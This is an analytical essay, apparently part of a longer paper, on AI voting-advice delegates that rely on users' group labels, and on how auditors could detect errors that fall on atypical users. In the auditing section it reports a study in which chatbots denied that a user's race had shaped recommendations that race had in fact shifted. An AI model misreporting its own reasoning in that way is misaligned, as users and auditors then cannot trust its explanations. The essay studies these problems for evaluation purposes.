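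Average error rates don't show whether the same people are misjudged each time. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical in which three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. The error rate is 20% whether or not the companies reject the same people. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job, but if each rejects a different pair, everyone still has offers.

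To see how often systems fail together, one can compare the observed rate with the rate that chance would produce:

*H* = share of cases that all systems get wrong / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the error rates of the *k* systems. If their mistakes are unrelated, *H* is about 1. Toups and colleagues looked at commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 that recognised speech, facial expressions or the mood of a text. On one set of spoken commands, products from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, so *H* was almost 5. In all eleven datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have by chance.

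Improvements to individual systems did little for the cases that every system got wrong. When one system improved, cases that both its competitors had got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. Some recordings may be harder than others, but the researchers had no trouble labelling examples that every system got wrong.

Delegates that rely on a group label would be an extreme case of this. Suppose three of them each recommend the majority view of conservatives and are wrong about 25% of users. If their mistakes were independent, all three would fail only 1.6% of users on a given measure. Because they use the same rule and the same base rate, they all fail the same 25%, and *H* is 16. Marta could consult all three and conclude from their agreement that the advice was sound.

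Chatbots differ, but they learn from much of the same text. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Comparing group averages would therefore miss part of the effect. Results for systems built on a shared base model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model.

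The evidence on voting advice is also mixed. All five models in the Japanese test recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, but the two models that Parikh's studio tested in the United States, with no information about the voter, agreed in fewer than 10% of races. A second chatbot may therefore disagree with the first for reasons unrelated to Marta. Marta can also ignore every chatbot and vote as she likes, so the harm to her differs from the one that worried Creel and Hellman, in which a rejected job applicant cannot override the decision.

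### The work of correcting

Marta has to correct her delegate if she wants to keep using it. If the delegate drafts recommendations on ten measures for 100 users, and they disagree with an average of 2.5, they would need to make 250 corrections in total. Clara, who holds all the usual views, would make none and could safely skip reading the draft. If the delegate instead asked everyone about all ten measures, it would need 1,000 answers, but Clara and Marta would do the same amount of work. Drafting first reduces the total work by leaving it to the people who do not fit the group.

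Even a delegate that chooses its questions well would have to ask atypical people more questions. In the earlier example, after Marta said she wanted a path to citizenship, the chance that the delegate's best guess about her view on the death penalty was wrong rose from 25% to about 45%. Her answer made the label a worse guide to that view, so the delegate had more reason to ask about it.

Marta also has to reveal more than Clara, who gets good advice after giving two words. To get good advice, Marta has to tell a company where she disagrees with her political side. For a member of a strict religious community, a record of such disagreements could be dangerous if it leaked. If Marta switches to another chatbot, she has to start again.

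A defender of the delegate could reply that Marta should be compared with herself without any AI. She would then have had to study all ten measures, and the delegate may still save her time on the water bond and the court procedure. On that view she benefits, but less than others do. The reply works if she knows which recommendations to check. If she doesn't, she may save an hour but vote against her own views.

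### Whether errors cancel out

Errors about individuals might matter less if they cancel out in the vote count. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) gives the best evidence for this. It tested language models voting in place of real people, using data from US presidential elections and from Aarau, a Swiss town where residents chose which local projects should get public money.

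The models' choices matched those of the real voters 84.5% of the time in the American elections, but only 5.7% of the time in the Aarau vote and 28% in a survey held before it, where there were many projects to choose from. The collective results matched much better, by about 70% under two counting rules designed to give all parts of the electorate a fair share of the budget. One of them, equal shares, divides the money equally among voters and spends each person's part only on projects that person supported.

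Using a model helped more for likely abstainers than for voters in general, since an imperfect ballot may represent them better than none. The study used older models such as GPT-4o Mini, but its main point, that errors about individuals can cancel out in the total, does not depend on how good the models are. If 60 of 100 people support a measure, and a model misreads ten supporters and ten opponents, the total is still 60.

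This works only when the mistakes point in different directions. Let *b* be the average error in a group's vote, *s* the random variation in individual errors and *N* the number of voters. If the random parts are independent, the expected squared error in the total is

*b*² + *s*²/*N*

With a million voters, the random part nearly disappears, but *b*² stays the same. Qi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Aarau study, accept that random errors cancel out when votes are counted, but warn that a group's shared errors do not and can change the winner of a close election.

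A delegate that follows the label makes errors of exactly this kind, because every mistake within a group moves a vote towards the group's majority. Suppose conservatives are 55% of voters and 60% of them oppose a measure, while progressives are the other 45% and 90% of them support it. Real support is

0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 62.5%

If everyone voted as such a delegate recommended, the measure would fail with 45% support. It would have passed with the votes of the conservatives who wanted it, 22% of all voters, but the delegate recommends that they all vote against it. Errors in two groups can offset each other if the groups are equally large and equally divided, but nothing ensures that they are.

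An effect this large is unrealistic for now, since only about 3% of American adults in the Pew survey wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to vote. Even if the errors cancelled perfectly and the count came out right, Marta and the user whose mistake offset hers would both have voted against what they wanted.

### Parties, small groups and developers

Parties that chatbots overlook can lose votes, and for a small party even a small loss can be decisive. In the 2025 German election, BSW officially won 4.98% of the vote, just under the 5% that a party normally needs to enter parliament. Chatbots could have kept it out by sending a small share of its potential voters to other parties, although nobody has shown that this happened.

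Parties may also adapt by copying the Japanese Communist Party, whose free website seems to have helped it with AI models. More worryingly, parties could listen less to members who disagree. If delegates automatically steered the partisans whom Hillygus and Shields studied back to their own party, that party would have less reason to offer them anything.

The harm is probably greatest for dissenters within small groups. Suppose a religious minority makes up 4% of a delegate's users, and a quarter of its members reject the group's usual view on a ballot measure. If the delegate is wrong about all of them, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. These dissenters are a minority both in the country and in their own community, where leaders may speak for everyone. Voting is one of the few ways their view counts as much as anyone else's, but the delegate casts their vote according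 to their community's view.

Developers bear little of the harm from these errors. A user who votes against her own values on a court procedure measure seldom finds out, so she does not complain or cancel her subscription. She would also struggle to prove a loss, since one vote almost never changes a result. But every user notices when the AI asks an extra question, and some may leave because of it. A developer that tracks only complaints and usage would therefore have its AI ask too few questions, even when the answers are worth far more to users than the time they take.

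Regulation could shift some of the burden of these errors. In its 2025 statement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argued that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy and consistency. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

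The authority also wants developers to stop their chatbots from giving any voting advice, and notes that the safeguards developers have announced often fail. A ban that worked would protect CDA supporters from being directed to the PVV, but it would also take advice away from people with little interest in politics, who gained the most in the German test.

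## How the errors could be detected

A developer looking for these errors would probably start by measuring how often its delegate's advice fits users' views. That figure can be high even if the advice doesn't fit the views of most users who disagree with their group.

### Checks that miss the errors

Suppose auditors test two AI delegates on one ballot measure. They recruit 1,000 users with the same group label, of whom 700 hold the group's usual view and 300 do not, and count how many of each delegate's recommendations match the user's own view.

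| Recommendations that fit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the usual view | 680 of 700 (97%) | 581 of 700 (83%) |
| Users without it | 120 of 300 (40%) | 219 of 300 (73%) |
| All users | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Both systems score 80% overall, a total that mostly reflects typical members because they make up most of the users. But System A makes 180 of its 200 errors on the 300 dissenters, while System B makes 81 of its 200 on them. System B makes 99 fewer errors on dissenters but 99 more on typical members, so it is not better for everyone. A developer that looked only at the total would miss this tradeoff.

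Running the delegate again would not help much, since Claude repeated even its wrong predictions in the American election tests. User complaints are not a reliable check either, because people can fail to notice that a choice is not theirs. Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers in a series of pairs. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and one praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate".

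The participants had no stake in these answers and could not see the two side by side. People may notice more swaps when the subject matters to them, but even in an earlier experiment on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, they noticed only between a third and a half.

She could also ask the delegate whether her label had influenced its advice. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots answer such questions accurately. The researchers sent seven models, all since replaced, about 120,000 invented requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations. Some requests stated the user's race, while others only hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group. The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations.

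The models' responses usually acknowledged the influence of race when a non-white user had stated her race, but did so at most 7.7% of the time when she had only hinted at it. The denials were often wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses denied that a Black user's race had mattered, the neighbourhoods recommended were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no clue about race. The researchers report such gaps for every model, though some were negligible, such as 11.18% compared with 11.17% for GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users.

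A model that answers such a question has no record of its reasons, so it may just produce a plausible explanation. Later tests confirm that identity affects recommendations. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that a Mistral model recommended universities with 41% lower reputation scores to users it took to be poor than to users it took to be rich. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) found that age and gender similarly affected film and music recommendations from newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These tests examined the recommendations, not what the models said about them, so it is unclear whether current models would still deny the influence.

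### Sorting people by the answer being predicted

The auditors divided users by their view on the measure, which is what the delegate had to predict. Almost any predictor scores worse on dissenters when auditors divide people this way, so System A's 40% does not prove that the system relies on a stereotype.

A delegate can make the best possible use of its information about users and still be wrong more often about those who do not hold the usual view. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, it correctly estimates that 800 each have an 80% chance of holding the usual view and the other 200 each have a 30% chance. It recommends the usual view to the 800, which suits 640 of them, and the opposite view to the 200, which suits 140. It is therefore right about 640 of the 700 users who hold the usual view (91%), but only 140 of the 300 who do not (47%). It had no information that could distinguish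 the 160 dissenters among the 800 from the other 640.

Forecasters face the same problem when the public judges them only after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated one forecaster who used all the available information and another who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the first had an average error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the second did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. Likewise, a delegate that always recommended the opposite of the group's usual view would get a perfect score on a test that included only dissenters.

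*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the prediction instead of the outcome, for instance by checking everyone to whom the delegate gave an 80% chance. This avoids the distortion caused by grouping cases by outcome, but a delegate that knows only the group label can still pass the check, so auditors also need a way to identify atypical people.

Evaluators might ask users 20 questions, use ten to sort the users by how often each departs from her group, and test the delegate only on the other ten. The sorting then does not depend on the answers the delegate has to predict.

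In the earlier example of loosely related departures (*ρ* = 0.2), the average member has a 25% chance of departing from the group on any issue. If she has departed on *k* of ten other issues, her chance of departing on the next one is

(1 + *k*) / 14

The chance is 7% for someone who has never departed from the group in ten answers and 43% for someone who has departed five times. If the delegate has seen those answers and still puts the chance at 25% for both people, it is ignoring evidence about them. If it has not seen the answers, the difference shows how much it could learn by asking.

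Even the best delegate would make more mistakes about the second person, since its best guess about her is wrong 43% of the time. So a lower score for atypical users is not enough to show a fault. Auditors should also check whether a simple statistical model with the same information does better on the same people.

Zhuoxiong Gan and Qiang Dong measured typicality in a similar way. They calculated how popular the films or songs in a user's history were among people of the same age or gender, then tested recommendations against the user's later choices. The less typical a user's tastes were, the further they moved the group's favourites down that user's list. Together with a fixed adjustment, this cut the pull towards the group's favourites by 62% on average. Political views may be harder to adjust for, because most people have discussed far fewer ballot measures with a chatbot than they have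 watched films.

### Swapping the label

A label-swap test shows whether the label itself changes the advice. Auditors write a profile that includes a person's stated views, such as Marta's support for repealing the death penalty. They run it once with the word "conservative", once with "liberal" and once with neither, and keep everything else the same.

On the death penalty, the recommendation should be the same all three times, because the profile already gives her view. On measures she has not mentioned, some change is reasonable, since a label can be evidence of her views. The auditors would then have to check whether the change matches how much conservatives and liberals who share her other views differ on those measures.

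Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers, so the auditors need to measure that effect separately. Gan and Dong gave models a user's history of 25 films or songs and asked for recommendations. They either reworded the request without changing its meaning, or kept the original wording and added a sentence such as "The user's profile: gender is female." They scored the change in the list from 0, for identical lists, to 1, for lists with nothing in common.

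Rewording alone changed the lists by 0.45 to 0.61, depending on the model and dataset. Adding the identity sentence changed them by 0.52 to 0.64, only 0.03 to 0.08 more than rewording in each case. An auditor who had not tried rewording would have blamed the label for a change that was mostly due to the models' sensitivity to wording. But the identity sentence did have a small extra effect, which consistently shifted the lists toward what the user's group likes. The researchers did not try adding an irrelevant sentence, which might also have changed the lists more than rewording did.

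*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports an experiment that swapped the political labels in voter profiles. The profiles described participants in America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters discussed policy and answered the same survey before and after. Each profile gave a party label and 12 other facts, such as age, race, income and state. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as each person before and after reading a balanced briefing, and the researchers measured how its answers about the opposing party changed on a scale from 0 to 10.

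When the researchers labeled the 194 Democrats as Democrats, the model's answers fell by 1.49 points after the briefing. When they labeled the same people as Republicans, the answers fell by 1.87 points. For the 132 Republicans, the answers fell by 1.59 points with their own label and 1.72 with the Democratic one, a difference small enough to be chance. The label therefore had a clear effect only for profiles based on Democrats.

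The other 12 facts also had an effect. Among profiles with the same party label, those based on Democrats differed from those based on Republicans by 0.23 to 0.28 points. Hiding the label would therefore not stop a model from treating people differently by demographic group.

This experiment is weak evidence about Marta's main problem, because the profiles contained no stated views that the label could override. The statements also referred to "those people", meaning the other party, so changing the label changed both who was supposedly answering and whom the model was judging. A better test would change the label but keep the questions and the person's opinions the same. Liu and colleagues came close by pairing the same opinion with different groups, but the models they tested date from 2023.

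A delegate can also pass a label-swap test and still produce unequal results. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that models choosing social media posts gave some demographic groups of authors more visibility without being told who wrote the posts. The models preferred topics and styles that were more common in some groups, and telling them the author's identity in addition to the text changed little. The study concerns authors rather than people seeking advice, but a voting delegate could infer a user's group from the way she writes.

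### Comparing advice with the person's own answers

A label-swap test can show that the advice depends on a label, but not whether the advice is right. To judge that, the auditors need to know what the person thinks. They can have the delegate record its recommendations without showing them to her. The auditors then give her a neutral explanation of each measure, ask for her decision, and compare it with the recommendation.

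Mistakes in people's answers can distort the comparison. Suppose that 10% of the 1,000 users in the audit give an answer that does not match their real view. Of the 700 who hold the usual view, 70 would look like dissenters, as would 270 of the 300 real dissenters. About a fifth of these 340 apparent dissenters would be typical members, and System A would seem to be right about roughly 32% of dissenters instead of 40%. Asking people twice, some time apart, would help the auditors estimate how much of the gap comes from such mistakes.

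The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Someone who has received several bad recommendations may stop using the delegate, and would then be missing from a survey of its current users. The auditors should therefore select people for the survey when they start using the delegate, and follow up with those who stop.

A person's views can also change once she learns more about a measure. Ahmed Wali and Hassaan Tayyab tested whether models predict such changes by comparing the models' answers with those of real people before and after a briefing. On average, people's scores on five statements about the other party fell by 0.21 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores fell by 1.36 points, and GPT-5.1's rose by 0.50. The researchers conclude that Gemini exaggerated the effect of the briefing more than sixfold and that GPT-5.1 got its direction wrong.

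The sixfold figure is probably misleading. Four of the statements criticise the other party, but the fifth says that its supporters have good reasons for their views. The researchers averaged all five scores without reversing the fifth, so they counted greater respect for the other side as greater hostility. With that score reversed, hostility fell by about 0.62 points among people and 1.31 with Gemini, roughly twice as much. With GPT-5.1, hostility still rose, by 0.53 points, when it should have fallen.

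The people also joined moderated discussions and heard from experts, whereas the models only read a briefing, so we would not expect them to match exactly. Still, a delegate that correctly predicts Marta's first reaction to a measure could be wrong about what she would think after reading the official guide. The auditors have to decide which of the two the delegate should predict.

### Checking combined groups

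Errors can also be concentrated among people who share a combination of labels. Suppose a delegate gives wrong advice to 200 of 1,000 users, an error rate of 20%. The error rate is also 20% among the 500 conservatives and among the 200 Catholics. But the delegate gives wrong advice to 30 of the 50 users who are both, an error rate of 60%. The auditors would miss this if they checked one label at a time.

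In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. They proposed checking a very large number of combinations of groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later findings that common methods for making algorithms fair to single groups often leave them unfair to combinations of groups.

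The researchers judge each group by its size as well as by how differently the system treats it. Applied to wrong advice, their score would be

share of users in the group × difference from the overall error rate

The conservative Catholics score 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so auditors who investigated every score above 0.01 would find the problem. But a group that made up only 1% of users, such as young conservative Catholic women, would score 0.004 with the same error rate, and the auditors would not investigate it. The researchers accept this limit because an error rate based on a few people is unreliable.

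To measure an error rate of about 25% to within five percentage points, auditors need about 290 people from the group. If the group makes up 1% of users, they would have to survey about 29,000 users, or find its members some other way.

There are also too many combinations to check one by one. With ten yes-or-no traits, a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. If the auditors tested 1,000 groups separately at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would look unfair by chance. Michael Kearns and his co-authors also prove that no efficient method can be expected to find the worst-treated group in every case, though ordinary machine-learning methods often work well in practice.

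Auditors have to define groups by facts they could have known beforehand. They can't start from the people who got bad advice because, as Kearns and his co-authors point out, any imperfect system looks unfair when the group is defined as the people it got wrong.

A related method, multicalibration, both checks and corrects a system's predictions. It requires the predicted probabilities to match how often the predicted events happen within every sufficiently large group on a long list, including groups that overlap (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*).

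The procedure starts with a set of predictions and looks for a group in which the average result for people with the same predicted probability differs noticeably from that probability. It adjusts the predictions for those people and repeats the search until no such group remains.

In the earlier example of 200 conservatives, the procedure would lower the probability that someone who wants a path to citizenship opposes repeal from 75% to about 55%. It would raise the probability to about 83% for the other 145, of whom 120 oppose repeal.

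Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors prove that these corrections need not make the predictions noticeably less accurate overall. By contrast, requiring equal error rates for typical members and dissenters could force a delegate to give worse advice to many people in order to close a gap it could not have avoided.

But multicalibration also needs enough people in each group. In the researchers' general method, the upper limit on the number of examples needed becomes about 2.8 times as high when the smallest group is half as large, and about 45 times as high when the permitted error is halved. Multicalibration also can't help if the delegate has no information about its users except their label, because it then has no way to divide them. Even with more information, the guarantee applies to group averages, so the delegate could still be wrong about Marta.

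### When the delegate should ask

An audit can show that a delegate often misjudges people like Marta, but it needs a question to find out whether it is misjudging her. The earlier rule was to ask when the chance of a misfit times the loss is greater than the cost of the question. It assumed that her answer would settle the matter, but people sometimes misread a question, so a more exact rule is to ask when

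(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong if the AI doesn't ask her, *r* is the chance that it is still wrong after she answers, *L* is the loss from a wrong recommendation, and *c* is the loss from asking the question. If answers are always reliable, *r* is zero.

With the earlier figures, a question takes Marta half a minute, a wrong recommendation on any of the four measures she cares about loses her ten minutes, and 5% of answers are wrong. If the chance of a misfit on each measure is 25%, asking saves an expected (0.25 − 0.05) × 10 = 2 minutes per measure, four times as long as the question takes. The delegate should ask about all four, and if she answers accurately, it will avoid all three misfits.

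The other six measures matter less to her. If a wrong recommendation on one of them is as bad for her as losing a minute and a half, asking is at first worth only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 minutes, so the delegate should not ask. But she departed on three of the first four issues. If departures are loosely related, as before, she has a 50% chance of departing on the next. Asking is then worth 0.45 × 1.5 ≈ 0.68 minutes, so the delegate should continue. Clara gave the usual answer to all four questions and has only a 12.5% chance of departing on the next, so the delegate can stop asking her.

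This works only if *q* is realistic. A developer might estimate it by running the model several times and counting how often its answer changes. For a model as consistent as Claude was in the American test, that would put *q* under 1%, far below the model's real error rate. Even a perfectly reliable answer from her would then seem worth less than 0.1 minutes on the death penalty, and the delegate would never ask. The delegate should instead use error rates from an audit, preferably for people who depart from their group about as often as she does.

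The delegate also has to learn how much each measure matters to her, perhaps by showing her the list and asking which ones she cares about. For someone who risks harm if others learn of her views, *c* should include that risk as well as her time. If the expected loss is too small to justify a question, the delegate can still mark its recommendation as a guess.

### Approval after the advice

Letting users reject recommendations they dislike does not replace these checks, because receiving advice may itself lead a user to approve of it. Some of Wu's participants defended answers they had rejected minutes earlier, and Wu cites an experiment in which secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. So if Marta approves a recommendation to keep the death penalty, her approval does not show that the delegate predicted her view correctly.

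Auditors can measure how much seeing a recommendation raises users' agreement with it by asking a random half of users for their views before they see it and the other half afterwards. If the recommendation matches 80% of answers in the first half and 90% in the second, seeing it raised agreement by about ten points. A developer that counted only approvals would report 90%.

Some of those ten points may come from good reasons. A user who learns that a measure would cost more than she expected can sensibly change her mind, and her new opinion is as much her own as the old one. Researchers could test whether people are responding to reasons or to the recommendation itself by giving everyone the same arguments for both sides and randomly varying only whether the delegate recommends yes or no. If 60% vote yes after a yes recommendation and 40% vote yes after a no recommendation, the difference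 comes from the recommendation alone.

Randomly assigning recommendations in a real election would mean deliberately giving some voters advice that does not fit them. Researchers could instead use past ballot measures from other states and tell participants afterwards that the recommendations were random. But people may think less carefully about a vote that doesn't count, so the recommendations could have a smaller effect in a real election.
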